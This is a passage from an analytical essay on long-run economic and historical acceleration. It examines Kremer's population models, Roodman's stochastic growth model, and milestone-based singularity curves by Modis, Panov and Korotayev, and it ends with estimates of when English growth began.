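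The modern figures contribute most of that 92%, because population and growth were both tiny until recently. When he gave longer periods more weight, the share fell to 62%, but the slope hardly changed, at 0.50. Three other population series gave slopes of 0.50, 0.52 and 0.82. He also found that growth accelerated well before industry. Population grew less than 0.00073% a year between 200,000 and 10,000 BCE, 0.037% a year between 10,000 BCE and the year 1, and 0.073% a year between the years 1 and 1600.

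When he estimated B from the data, the weighted estimates were 1.03 using data up to 1990 and 1.22 using data up to 1970. The unweighted estimates were 1.43 and 0.91, respectively. All four are well above zero, but they do not establish how strongly population size affects growth. They also do not show that population causes growth, since another slowly accelerating process could produce the same pattern.

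Kremer therefore looked for regions that had different numbers of inventors and no contact with each other. Around 10,000 BCE, melting ice raised the sea and flooded the land bridges between several parts of the world. If population densities were similar everywhere at that point, the larger regions had more inventors and should have advanced faster. He compared the regions' densities around 1500, just after Europeans restored contact with the Americas, and calculated the density the model would give for each region with the model's speed set to match the Old World.

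| Region | Land area, million km² | People per km², about 1500 | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85, by construction |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 | not calculated |

Larger regions also had more advanced technology. The Americas had cities and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australia had foragers with boomerangs and spear-throwers. The Tasmanians had neither of those tools and had also lost the ability to make bone tools. The last people on Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If population had no effect, the chance of the four inhabited regions ranking in this order would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

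This is better evidence of a causal link than the world regression, because a worldwide trend cannot explain why isolated regions diverged. But there are only five regions, and a large landmass also has more climates and more species to domesticate, so the ranking may not be due to inventors. The model also fits the order of the regions better than the size of the differences between them. It predicts about a sixth of the actual density of the Americas, and matching the Old World requires a speed about six times the one from the world regression. Kremer suggests that slow contact across the Sahara and errors in the early population figures may explain part of the gap.

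He presented continuous acceleration as an alternative to models in which economies stagnate until they suddenly take off. In those models, most of history is stagnation, despite inventions such as the wheel, the plough and the compass. But he also found signs of a break around 1800 when he used only data from before population growth began to slow.

### Letting accidents change what follows

Fitting a smooth curve to the historical figures means treating each departure from it as a temporary error. The Black Death, for example, lowers one or two points, and later points return to the curve. This conflicts with the idea behind the curve, that size drives growth. If it does, a disaster that destroys a third of the economy should also slow later growth, by about a fifth if B is 0.55. A lucky early invention should speed up later growth, and its benefits should compound.

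Kremer's regressions partly address this problem by predicting each period's growth from the population at its start. But they attach a single random error to each period's growth, and Roodman shows that this is inconsistent when growth depends on size. A shock in the first five years changes the growth rate for the next five, so applying a rule for five-year steps twice does not produce the same rule for ten-year steps. Early shocks have far more time to accumulate in the longest periods in the data.

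Roodman's paper dates from June 2020, and he posted it on the preprint server arXiv in May 2026. His solution is to let shocks arrive at every instant:

dY = (s × Y^(1+B) + δ × Y) dt + σ × Y^(1+B/2) dW

Y is gross world product and dY is its change over a very short time, dt. The first term is the feedback from size to growth, as in the 1960 equation. In the second term, δ is a constant rate of growth or decay. The last term contains dW, a tiny step of a random walk, and σ sets the size of the shocks. Dividing by Y gives a growth rate of s × Y^B + δ plus a random shock. Because each shock changes Y, it also changes every later growth rate.

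He chose the form of the random term partly for convenience, because it lets him replace Y with X = Y^(−B). Output is infinite when X falls to zero. X follows an equation that finance theorists use for interest rates. The equation has an exact solution, which gives the whole range of likely outcomes for a gap of any length, so one model can cover both a 5,000-year gap and a ten-year gap. In simulated histories with a known B, his estimates of B had a spread of 0.05, compared with 0.136 for regressions like Kremer's.

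This is convenient, but it means that B determines both growth and the size of shocks. At the 2019 level of output, the fitted values imply yearly shocks with a standard deviation of about 10% of output. But in his own series, annual growth stayed between about −1% and 7% from 1950 to 2019.

### What the world output figures give

His main series starts in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people, each producing $400 a year in 1990 prices. It ends in 2019 with world output of $73.6 trillion. Roodman fitted the model to four versions of the data:

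| Start of series | Figures used after 1950 | B (standard error) | Median year of infinite output | Chance of never exploding, from 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BCE | every year | 0.52 (0.03) | 2060 | 5 × 10^−139 |
| 1,000,000 BCE | every ten years | 0.63 (0.04) | 2041 | 7 × 10^−44 |
| 10,000 BCE | every year | 0.43 (0.04) | 2073 | 4 × 10^−154 |
| 10,000 BCE | every ten years | 0.55 (0.05) | 2047 | 8 × 10^−70 |

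He mildly prefers the last version because it begins after the appearance of language, which probably changed how ideas spread, and because its ten-year spacing removes some short-term ups and downs that would bias B downwards. The standard error on 2047 is eight years. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) reports a similar shape for world output from the year 1 to 1973. Its curve is a quadratic hyperbola, in which output is proportional to one over the square of the time left, which corresponds to a B of 0.5.

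In his plain-language account, Roodman describes simulated runs of the model as alternative histories. All start from the same output in 10,000 BCE, but one explodes by 3000 BCE and others have not exploded by 5000 CE. The median run explodes in 1527. The real series stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations, and Roodman calls the model the best statistical representation of world economic history he has seen.

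If the model instead starts a million years ago, the version with annual recent data implies a 98% chance that our ancestors' growth would never have taken off. Either humanity was extremely lucky or, as Roodman accepts, the model leaves out something important. It treats output as a single quantity, so it cannot represent the Malthusian balance that kept income per person nearly flat for so long.

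The chance of about 10^−69 that an explosion never happens is calculated on the assumption that the equation is true. Once output is large, the equation's feedback term is thousands of times larger than its decay term, and no term represents falling fertility or a shortage of resources. Only an extraordinary run of bad luck could then prevent an explosion. The chance is tiny because of how the equation is built, and it doesn't measure how likely the equation is to be true.

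The date of 2047 is also less certain than its standard error suggests. At the 2019 level of output, the fitted values imply growth of about 7% a year, but output in the series grew only about 3.5% a year from 2010 to 2019. The 2047 projection therefore assumes that the growth rate doubles immediately. If we start from the observed rate and keep B at 0.55, output becomes infinite around 2070.

The same weakness appears in Roodman's checks. When he fitted the model only to data before 1820, output in that year was at the 95th percentile of the model's predictions, and the next two points were above the 90th. All four points since 1990 were low relative to its predictions. He also found, using a formal test, that the errors were not independent of each other. He rejects constant growth very firmly, but the hypothesis he rejects is one average growth rate for all 12,000 years, not a series of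 eras like Hanson's.

Fitting the model to population gives a B of 0.56, about half of Kremer's 1.03, and moves the median explosion year to 2175. The model fails badly for income per person, where the median simulated history reaches infinite income before 6600 BCE.

### Instability instead of infinity

Roodman does not expect infinite output. When a model predicts infinity, something that was once safe to leave out has usually become important, and Roodman discusses several possibilities. His equation assumes that investment and invention take effect instantly, which may be accurate enough when growth is 1% a year but not when it is 1% an hour. It also assumes that people keep dividing their income between consumption and investment in the same way, however strange their circumstances become. Finally, it leaves out the limit on how much energy reaches the Earth.

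To see how natural resources might affect growth, he simulated an economy whose production uses up a slowly renewing natural stock. Output took off as before, but then the stock collapsed and output fell to zero. The feedback that produces an explosion can therefore also produce a crash. He also ran the same economy twice with starting stocks of technology, capital and education that differed by about 0.3%. In one run the economy stayed poor forever, and in the other it exploded around 1800.

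This is why he treats the infinity as a sign of instability. A system that grows faster as it gets larger tends to diverge from any steady path, and we cannot use the equation to predict what happens when the system reaches a limit. I think this is the most defensible reading of the result, but it is a much weaker claim than a predicted date. It is compatible with a great acceleration, an environmental collapse or some mixture of the two.

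### Why steady growth needs an explanation

The theoretical case for continuous acceleration does not depend on data from ancient times. The standard growth model, which Robert Solow and Trevor Swan developed in the 1950s, takes the growth rates of technology and the workforce as given. Capital adjusts until the economy grows in step with them. Roodman argues that such models produce steady growth only because they assume it.

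Suppose instead that people use output to increase every input, by building machines, raising children, and funding schooling and research. If people and machines double, output doubles. If technology doubles too, output quadruples. There is then four times as much output to reinvest in inputs that are only twice as large, so their growth rate doubles. Constant growth is possible only if the parameters happen to balance exactly.

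Many economists reply that ideas are getting harder to find. Roodman recalculates an estimate of this effect by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues for the United States since 1930, and finds that after each 1% improvement in technology, a dollar of research adds about 3% less to it. But his estimate for the whole of history shows no clear trend in returns to research. Even with the pessimistic US figure, growth still accelerates in his formula. The figure corresponds to a B of about 0.15, so each doubling takes about 90% as long as the one before, provided that output is still used to increase every input.

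Falling fertility is a stronger reply because it removes that condition. Kremer had already included it in the fuller version of his model. As technological progress speeds up, population growth eventually cannot keep pace, so income per person rises. Above a certain income, people have fewer children, so population growth slows without any famine or shortage of land.

What happens next depends on how hard ideas are to find. In one version, Kremer chose values that fit both the long acceleration and modern growth. With those values, population growth of 1% a year supports technological growth of 2% a year, and if the population stops growing, technological growth gradually falls to zero. The growing difficulty of finding ideas can therefore end the acceleration when fertility also falls, but not on its own. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) likewise concludes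 that growth theory combined with the fall in fertility can explain both 10,000 years of acceleration and 150 years of steady growth in the richest countries.

Roodman is not fully convinced. US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, yet income per person kept growing at a similar pace. A rising share of people working in research could have made up the difference for a time, but that share cannot rise forever. Machines that could do research would restore the older feedback, because more output could again lead to more inventors. Roodman considers AI the most plausible cause of another great increase in output. Davidson's report assesses how likely growth is to exceed 30% a year by 2100.

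## The view that major events have come ever faster since the early universe

Some writers think that the acceleration began billions of years before there were people, and that the origin of life, the first animals, farming and the Internet all lie on a single curve. The idea that more people produce more inventions could explain only the human part of that curve. These writers have no quantity, such as population or output, to track over such a long time, so they measure the speed of change by how soon each major event follows the one before.

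### How Modis merged the lists

The best-known set of dates comes from Theodore Modis, a physicist and business forecaster in Switzerland. Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, combined thirteen lists of turning points between the big bang and the present. The lists' sources included the astronomer Carl Sagan, the American Museum of Natural History, the Encyclopaedia Britannica and the Nobel Prize-winning biochemist Paul Boyer. Most lists covered only part of the span because each specialist concentrated on one field.

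The merged data contained 302 events. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) explains that he sorted them into time buckets on a logarithmic scale, so that a bucket covers far more years in the distant past than in recent history. He treated each cluster of events from several lists as one "canonical" milestone and generally gave it the average date. Averaging made some dates too recent. For example, the milestone that includes the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs is dated to 55 million years ago instead of 66 million. He ended up with 28 milestones, from the big bang to the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome.

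To turn dates into amounts of change, he defined the importance of a milestone as the change it introduces multiplied by the time until the next one. He then assumed that all 28 were equally important. The change that each one introduces is therefore inversely proportional to the gap after it:

change = importance / years until the next milestone

The next milestone after the Renaissance came 314 years later, and the next one after modern physics came 50 years later, so modern physics counts as about six times as much change as the Renaissance. By the same rule, it counts as 11 million times as much change as the first multicellular life, which came 570 million years before the next milestone. The calculation doesn't depend on what the events were. In Modis's 2012 table, agriculture is 19,200 years old and techniques for starting fire are 11,000 years old. A later analyst thought this was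 a misprint and switched the two events, which didn't change any of the curves he fitted.

### From gaps to a milestone rate

Kurzweil plotted each event's age on the horizontal axis and the time to the next event on the vertical axis, both on log scales. A GitHub user, inspired12, copied his data in *Countdown to Singularity (Log and Linear)*. In that copy, the first point is the origin of life, 3.7 billion years ago, and the next event, complex cells and multicellular organisms, follows 2.4 billion years later. Later points fall close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present. Kurzweil published this "countdown" plot for his own list of events, for fifteen lists combined, and for Modis's canonical milestones.

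The Russian physicist Alexander Panov did something similar in 2003 without knowing about Modis's work. He plotted the number of milestones per year instead of the gap between them. This rate is one divided by the gap, so a gap of 125 years, like the one between the Industrial Revolution and modern physics on Modis's list, corresponds to a rate of 0.008 a year. His chart is a mirror image of Kurzweil's, but it is easier to fit an equation to a rising rate than to a shrinking gap.

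Andrey Korotayev of HSE University in Moscow fitted that equation, first in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018) and again in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* (2025). He used Modis's milestones as Kurzweil had published them, without the big bang, and then Panov's list. For each list he looked for the end date that gave the best fit to

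rate = C / (years before the end date)^β

where C and β are constants.

| | Modis's list | Panov's list |
|---|---|---|
| Number of events | 27 | 20 |
| First event | Milky Way, 10 billion years ago | Origin of life, 4 billion years ago |
| Last event | Internet and genome sequencing, 1995 | Collapse of the Communist bloc, 1991 |
| C | 2.054 | 1.886 |
| β | 1.003 | 1.01 |
| Best end date | 2029 | 2027 |
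| R-squared | 0.9989 | 0.9991 |

R-squared is the share of the variation that a curve accounts for, so these fits are almost perfect. Since β is so close to 1, Korotayev simplifies the first equation to

rate = 2.054 / (2029 − year)

This gives about one milestone per century around 1829, one per thousand years around 29 CE and one per billion years two billion years ago. The milestone rate follows the same hyperbolic growth as population in the 1960 equation, with a scale exponent of 1.

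Kurzweil calls the pattern exponential, but Korotayev argues that this is a mistake. When he fits an exponential to the same dates, R-squared drops to 0.28. An exponential has a constant doubling time, but on Modis's list the rate of milestones took about a billion years to double early in the history of life and only decades in the 20th century.

Some of the confusion may come from the choice of axes. If each gap between milestones is about half as long as the one before, the rate doubles with every milestone, so it grows exponentially with the milestone's number on the list. Modis plots the data this way and also describes the past as exponential. Plotted against calendar time, the same rate is hyperbolic. Kurzweil, however, did mean calendar time. In his email to Drum, printed in Washington Monthly, he wrote that the trend to extend was an exponential or a "double exponential" on a linear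 time axis, and that neither reaches a mathematical singularity. Korotayev is right that an ordinary exponential is the wrong curve, at least for the past.

### Three readings of the same dates

In his reply to Kelly, Kurzweil wrote that such charts show technological evolution emerging smoothly from the biological evolution that produced a tool-making species. He expects the acceleration to continue. In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, he estimates that the rate of paradigm shifts is doubling about every ten years, so that the 21st century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the old pace. Doubling every decade from 2000 to 2100 gives nearly 15,000 years, so his estimate is about right if the doubling time is. But the doubling time does not come from the milestones. Doubling every decade would multiply the rate by a million over two centuries, so if milestones were arriving every 25 years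 in 2000, they would have been arriving every 25 million years in 1800.

The historian Akop Nazaretyan took the hyperbola more literally. Korotayev reports that Nazaretyan claimed the curve becomes vertical around the middle of this century, with the intervals between transitions shrinking to zero.

Modis thinks the acceleration is ending. He fits two curves, an exponential and the bell-shaped curve that describes the yearly additions in logistic growth. The bell curve fits slightly better, and in his 2012 version it peaks in the mid-1990s. Modis calls the better fit and the position of the last point "weak arguments". He relies more on a different argument against the exponential, which is that it soon forecasts milestones every few days.

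He is right that they are weak. The last three gaps on his list are 125, 50 and 45 years. If the gap had kept roughly halving, the last milestone would have come around 1975. The slowdown therefore depends mostly on whether an event from the 1970s belongs on the list, and a historian of computing might well include the microprocessor.

*The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) uses a new list of 14 milestones, from the domestication of fire to AI, which it dates to 2023. The bell-shaped curve again fits well, with an R-squared of 0.98, and peaks between the Internet and AI. But no gap on the new list is longer than the one before it, and the last three are 46, 46 and 28 years. The data therefore show no decline, and the falling half of the curve is entirely extrapolation.

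Modis has two other reasons to expect a peak. One is an analogy with stirring cream into coffee, where the pattern is simple at the start, complicated in the middle and simple again once the mixture is uniform. The other is that, in his fit, the number of people added to the world each year peaks in 1997, and the complexity curve follows 23 to 25 years later, about the time it takes a newborn to grow up and contribute. He accepts that this does not prove causation.

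Korotayev agrees that change will slow, but for a different reason. He treats the end date as a sign that the old pattern is about to stop. Population growth stopped following its hyperbola in the early 1970s, about half a century before the predicted date. He thinks the milestone rate has probably passed its turning point too, and cites work by economists and others who find slower growth and innovation in recent decades. The milestones themselves show neither this slowdown nor Modis's decline. Korotayev's equation fits them closely up to the last event, so he has to infer the turning point from other data.

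*Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* likewise treats the milestones as compatible with either the first half of a logistic curve or the approach to a singularity. It links the logistic curve to limits on learning and on extracting energy. We would need evidence of such limits, or milestones from the coming decades, to choose between the two.

### Why an evenly spaced list gives a hyperbola

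All three readings assume that the close fit reveals something about the world. But any list whose dates are evenly spaced on a log scale will fit a hyperbola with an exponent of 1.

Suppose each event is r times closer to the end date than the one before. If an event happens x years before the end date, the next one happens x/r years before it. The gap between them is

gap = x − x/r = x × (r − 1)/r

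and the milestone rate is one divided by the gap:

rate = [r/(r − 1)] / x

This is Korotayev's equation, with C equal to r/(r − 1). For example, if events happen 1,600, 800, 400, 200 and 100 years before the end date, r is 2 and the gaps are 800, 400, 200 and 100 years. Each gap is half the time left, so the rate is exactly 2 divided by the time left.

Korotayev, like Kurzweil, gives each event the gap that follows it, so this formula is the right one for his data. A constant of 2.054 corresponds to an r of about 1.95. The list itself agrees fairly well with this. Going from the Milky Way, 10 billion years ago, to 1995, 34 years before the end date, takes 26 steps, and the average step cuts the time left by a factor of 2.1. (If he had used the gap before each event, C would equal 1/(r − 1) and r would have to be 1.49, which does not match the dates.)

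C therefore measures how finely a list-maker divides the past. If Modis had spaced three times as many events just as evenly, C would be nearly 5, but the exponent would still be 1 and the end date would not change. Panov's list is coarser, so its constant should be smaller. The two constants in the table look closer than they are because Panov's exponent is 1.01, and over four billion years that extra 0.01 lowers the predicted rate by about a fifth. With the exponent fixed at 1, the constants are about 1.97 for Modis and 1.67 for Panov. Each event on Modis's list is then about twice as close to the end date as the one before it, and each event on Panov's is about 2.5 times as close.

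An R-squared of 0.999 is also much less impressive than it sounds. If the curve were exact, the time left divided by the gap would be the same for every event on Modis's list, but it ranges from 1.3 for the first stone tools to 3.0 for the first mammals. Errors of this size barely lower R-squared, because the gaps range from 45 years to 6 billion years. Even 27 dates scattered at random on a log scale over the same span would typically give an R-squared of about 0.97.

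The real lists are more regular than random dates, and Modis's method may be partly responsible. It clusters events that fall close together on a log scale into one milestone, which removes the short gaps that randomly scattered dates would contain. This does not apply to Panov, who chose his milestones himself.

### The special present

A blog post, *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006), argues that people normally end up choosing events that are evenly spaced on a log scale when they try to cover a very long period and also reach the present. On an ordinary timeline of 10 billion years, all of recorded history would be too small to see. A list-maker who wants to include it needs a scale that gives recent times more room, and the obvious choice is a log scale, with marks at 10, 100 and 1,000 years ago and so on. Spreading events evenly over that scale makes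 the gap between one event and the next proportional to how long ago they happened.

People also remember recent events in more detail. The blogger suggests that someone living in 1600 could have listed as many momentous events from the previous century as we can from the 20th. We reduce that earlier century to the Reformation, but count radio, television, powered flight, nuclear weapons, transistors, the Internet and the genome as separate events.

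The blogger also plotted Modis's data on ordinary axes, where the points should fall on a straight line if the gaps between events are proportional to the time before the present. A straight line fitted to the data had an R-squared of only 0.7. Errors of hundreds of millions of years in the oldest gaps dominate this fit, whereas on log axes an error of a given percentage counts the same at any date.

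Sagan's list shows how the scale can determine the gaps between events. It comes from his "cosmic calendar", which compresses 15 billion years into one year, so that a day represents about 41 million years and a second about 475 years. Between 570 and 210 million years ago, Sagan lists nine consecutive gaps of 40 million years, or about one calendar day each. From the first Sumerian and Egyptian dynasties to the present, he lists ten consecutive gaps of 400 to 500 years, or about one calendar second each. Events don't accelerate within either period, but they come faster in the later one because the calendar has changed from days to seconds. Modis points out that this is the only one of his lists that covers the whole span from the big bang to the 20th century with its own dates.

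Modis himself takes the objection seriously. In an afterthought to his 2012 paper, he mentions that someone told him he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the Internet. He wonders whether people a thousand years from now will know what either was. He writes that if events seem less important as they get older, this alone could explain the exponential pattern in his milestones, and there may be no large-scale acceleration.

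List-makers could have produced this curve in a world with no acceleration, but that doesn't mean our world is like that. Life did exist for a very long time before the first animals, and population figures, which don't depend on anyone's choice of events, show faster growth in recent centuries. But milestones are evidence of acceleration only if we have reason to think a neutral observer would find as few major events between four and two billion years ago as Modis did. Bacteria changed a great deal in that time. Boyer's list alone has nine events from it, including several steps in how cells obtain energy, while Modis's merged list has only two, one at each end.

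### Whether the end date follows the observer

When Drum extended Kurzweil's chart in Washington Monthly, he got weekly inventions, as the log spacing implies. If each gap is about half the time between the events and the present, events a month ago should be about two weeks apart. The absurd result comes from setting the end date at the present, which nothing in the chart justifies.

Kelly's objection in The Technium has less force against Korotayev, who estimates the end date from the data. To see how much less, we can use Modis's list to draw the chart that Kelly imagines Benjamin Franklin making in 1800. If we remove everything after the Industrial Revolution and refit the curve with an exponent of 1, the best end date is about 2080, so Franklin would not have found a singularity due in 1800, though dates from the late 20th century to about 2200 fit almost as well.

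But Franklin would not have had Modis's list. A list from 1800 would probably have included several 18th-century events that Modis left out, and these would have brought the end date closer to 1800. According to Korotayev, the American historian Henry Adams actually did such a calculation in 1909, and two versions of his figures gave end dates of 1921, only 12 years away, and 2025.

The end date also depends heavily on the most recent entries. Moving the end date by 50 years changes the time between the start of farming and that date by less than half a percent, so events from thousands or millions of years ago have almost no influence on the result. Modis dates the milestone that combines the Internet and the genome to 1995. If he had used 2003, when scientists finished sequencing the human genome, the best-fitting end date would be nearly a decade later. Panov used a different technique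 on his own list and got 2004, 23 years earlier than Korotayev did. Fitting the same kind of hyperbola to Modis's 2026 list, which ends with AI, gives an end date of about 2038. These differences are far too large to treat 2029 as a prediction, even though they are small compared with billions of years.

### Choosing events to fit the curve

Before Kurzweil's book came out, Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for his work on virtual reality, made a broader complaint. In *Postscript Re*, Lanier (2000) asked whether Kurzweil was "stacking the deck" by picking points that fit the curves he wanted. A pessimist could start with Sputnik, continue through the Apollo programme and the space shuttle to the failed Mars missions of the late 1990s, and conclude that space exploration was winding down.

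In Lanier's example, moral progress also appears to accelerate toward a singularity. The intervals grow shorter between the American Revolution, the Civil War, women's suffrage, the civil rights struggle, the anti-war movement, women's liberation, gay rights and animal rights. As a child in the 1960s, he felt the process was heading for a climax around 1969. He thinks such trends are real but local, and that they end when they run out of room or other processes interfere.

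In *One Half an Argument* (2001), Kurzweil replied that adding more points only makes the trends clearer. He asked whether Lanier really thought a calculating device from 1901 could offer better value than one from 2001. He accepted that each technology follows an S-curve, but argued that a new one takes over when the old one is exhausted, as transistors took over from vacuum tubes.

This is a good answer for computers, because anyone can measure calculations per second per dollar, and an unfavourable device would appear as a point below the line. It doesn't help with a list of major events, because we can't measure whether the invention of zero belongs on it. Adding events to such a list also automatically shortens the gaps between them, and where the gaps are shortest depends on which period the list-maker knows best.

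### How independent the lists are

A pattern is less likely to come from one person's choices if many people with different interests produce it. Kurzweil's chart of fifteen lists relies on this idea, but the lists are not all independent. One is Modis's merged list, which he made from the others. Another contains Modis's own guesses, and a third, Boyer's, came without dates, so Modis supplied them. Modis acknowledges that only twelve of the lists were independent, and that those twelve heavily influenced his guesses and his dates for Boyer. Even among those twelve, two come from different parts of the same book.

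Most of the lists also end long before the period that determines the 2029 date. Several stop at early humans, and the museum's stops with Columbus. Only Modis's own list includes the Internet, and only one other, by the engineer Richard Coren, includes the rise of digital computing in the mid-20th century. The 2029 date therefore depends mainly on events Modis chose himself, and the other lists provide little support for it.

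Korotayev has a stronger case when he compares Modis with Panov. Neither knew about the other's work, and they had no sources in common. Modis used publications in English, while 18 of Panov's 30 references were by Russian scientists and nine more were Russian translations. Their lists are also quite different, and only the origin of life has much the same name and date on both. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov has seven, and few match closely.

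Korotayev says he had serious doubts about both lists at first, and he still has many complaints about their choice of events and dates. He changed his mind because two such different lists led to nearly the same equation. But the differences can also count against his conclusion. If there were an objective series of major transitions, two careful people working separately should have found many of the same ones. The lists agree much more on the spacing than on the events, which is what we would expect if both compilers had spread their choices evenly over a log scale. Because they used separate sources, copying can't explain the agreement, but a shared habit of spacing events this way still could.

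His other argument is that world population followed the same kind of hyperbola, with an end date of 2027 in the 1960 fit. This is the best available answer to the charge that the events were chosen selectively, because population figures do not depend on anyone's list of major events. The two curves give a plausible ratio of about one milestone per century for every billion people. The 2006 blogger had already suggested that population growth could explain the faster pace of the last two thousand years, and that the special present could account for the rest.

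However, the match covers only a small part of the milestone curve. The engineers' data began at the time of Christ, and only six of Modis's milestones are more recent. Population cannot explain why flowering plants followed mammals more quickly than animals followed complex cells. Yakovenko's figures also suggest that population has followed the hyperbola for only about three centuries. Korotayev writes that he would not take the closeness of the two end dates too seriously, because there is "a very high degree of coincidence" in it.

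## The view that the Industrial Revolution was a single break with its own causes

Hanson counts the Industrial Revolution as one of two jumps in human history, and Modis lists it as one of 28 milestones. Economic historians mostly study it on its own. It is the only great change in growth during which people kept detailed records of wages, harvests and trade. Many historians also trace it to causes, such as coal and experimental science, that had no part in the start of farming. If they are right, the Industrial Revolution gives little guidance on when another jump might come or how large it might be.

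The same records also show that the break was less sudden than people once thought.

### Adding up what England produced

The most direct way to date the change is to estimate output. Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*, describes how he and his co-authors did this for every year from 1270 to 1870. For farming, they multiplied the acreage of each crop by its yield, using manorial accounts up to 1492, inventories of farmers' estates from 1553 to 1720, and farm accounts after that. For industry, they used records such as cloth exports, working blast furnaces and the dues that tin producers paid. Some of the series rests on assumptions. For example, they assumed that housing and domestic service grew at the same rate as the population, and they filled the gap in farm records between 1492 and 1553 by estimating how much food people would have bought at the prices and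 wages of the time. An estimate for 1086 comes from Domesday Book, William the Conqueror's survey of English property.

The figures cover England up to 1700 and Great Britain after that. Output per person grew 0.13% a year between 1086 and 1700, and 0.48% a year between 1700 and 1870. It therefore slightly more than doubled in each period, although the first lasted 614 years and the second only 170. That is a clear acceleration, but 0.48% is only about a quarter of the US growth rate since 1870.

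In the 1980s, Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley sharply lowered economists' estimates of growth in the early Industrial Revolution. *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution* quotes Crafts's figures, in which output per person grew 0.31% a year in 1700–60 and 0.35% in 1780–1801. Estimates for the middle of the 19th century hardly changed. If Britain reached the same income through slower growth, it must have been richer at the start, so some of the growth must have happened before the factories.

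Broadberry finds that output per person grew slightly more slowly in the first half of the 19th century than in the decades after the Black Death or in the late 17th century. The population had been falling in both earlier periods, which left more land and capital for each survivor, but in the 19th century income per person rose while the population grew rapidly.

He thinks the Industrial Revolution had more to do with economies shrinking less often than with their growing faster. Suppose an economy grows 1.5% in good years and shrinks 2% in bad ones. With four bad years in each decade, it grows about 0.1% a year on average. With two, it grows about 0.8%, eight times as fast, although the good years are no better. A jump in the long-run growth rate therefore doesn't require a new and faster process of the kind Hanson looks for.

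### Working out productivity from wages

Output can also rise because people use more land, labour or capital. Productivity is the amount of output an economy gets from given quantities of all three. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimate it for England from 1250 to 1870 without relying on output figures. Their main data are real wages and population, which are among the best-measured series for such a long period. The simplest version of their method is

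log wage = constant + log productivity − α × log population

where α measures how strongly a larger population pushes wages down by crowding more workers onto the same land. They estimate it from the Black Death, which killed so many people that it should dominate any other change between the 1340s and the 1360s. This gives an α of 0.70, so halving the population would raise wages by about 62% with no change in productivity.

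England's population halved between 1300 and 1450, and wages rose. Then the population recovered and wages fell. By 1630, both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300, so productivity could not have grown much in between. After that, wages were higher than the earlier relationship between population and wages would predict, so productivity must have been rising.

Their main model adds capital and plagues, allows wages to affect population growth, and lets land become less important after 1760. In this model, productivity growth was zero until 1600, 2% per decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5% per decade from 1810. The last two rates are about 0.2% and 0.5% a year, with doubling times of roughly 350 and 140 years.

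Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson revised *When Did Growth Begin?* several times, so different growth figures are in circulation. Marginal Revolution's post of the same name (2021) quotes the first draft, which gave 4% per decade from 1600 to 1810 and then a rapid acceleration. Another draft gave 3% up to 1760 and 6% afterwards. The published article (2025) gives 2% for the first phase. The starting date of 1600 did not change.

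That date is the most likely one, but it is not certain. In the simple version, there is only a 73% chance that growth began before 1680. The date of the second change, 1810, was chosen in advance to represent the Industrial Revolution rather than estimated, so the results can't show whether productivity sped up in 1780, 1810 or 1830. The 95% ranges for growth in the two phases, 1 to 4% and 3 to 8% per decade, also overlap slightly.

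The estimate of zero growth before 1600 also has a range, from about −1% to 1% per decade. Kremer's world population figures would imply productivity growth of about 0.4% per decade between 1200 and 1500, well within that range. The English data are therefore consistent with both complete stagnation and the very slow growth that a theory of continuous acceleration predicts for those centuries.

### How coal changes the estimate

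The size of the later speed-up depends heavily on the model's assumptions about land. The simple version gives productivity growth of 4% per decade from 1600 and 19% from 1810, nearly a fivefold increase. Adding capital lowers these rates to 3% and 16%. When Bouscasse and colleagues also let the importance of land fall, the rate from 1810 drops to 5%.

Before steam power, most energy came from land, as food for workers, feed for animals or firewood. Coal removed that dependence. Energy use in England and Wales rose almost 11-fold between 1700 and 1850, and coal's share of it rose from half to 92%. In the model, a 1% increase in land raised output by 0.54% before 1760 and by 0.29% in 1860. Extra people no longer lowered wages as much, so in the model less productivity growth is enough to explain why wages rose while the population was growing quickly.

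The paper accepts that the switch to coal could count either as higher productivity or as a separate structural change. Output is therefore a better measure of whether the economy sped up, because estimates of productivity growth depend partly on how the switch is classified.

### Which quantity, and which part of the world

| Measure | Earlier growth per year | Later growth per year | Speed-up |
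|---|---|---|---|
| Total output, Crafts | 0.69% (1700–60) | 1.32% (1780–1801) | 1.9 times |
| Output per person, Crafts | 0.31% (1700–60) | 0.35% (1780–1801) | 1.1 times |
| Output per person, Broadberry | 0.13% (1086–1700) | 0.48% (1700–1870) | 3.7 times |
| Productivity, simple model | about 0.4% (1600–1810) | about 1.9% (from 1810) | 4.8 times |
| Productivity, main model | about 0.2% (1600–1800) | about 0.5% (from 1810) | 2.5 times |

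In Crafts's two rows, which cover the same economy in the same years, the growth rate of total output nearly doubled while that of output per person hardly rose, because most of the increase came from faster population growth. Hanson's theory is about total output, whereas historians who call the early Industrial Revolution gradual are often talking about output per person, so both can be right.

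None of these speed-ups is close to Hanson's factor of 60. At Crafts's rate for 1780–1801, British output would have doubled in about 53 years, not 15. Hanson's factor compares the farming era with the world economy of the late 20th century, after industry had spread far beyond Britain. It measures the whole transition, including catch-up growth in poorer countries, rather than how sharply growth changed where industry began.

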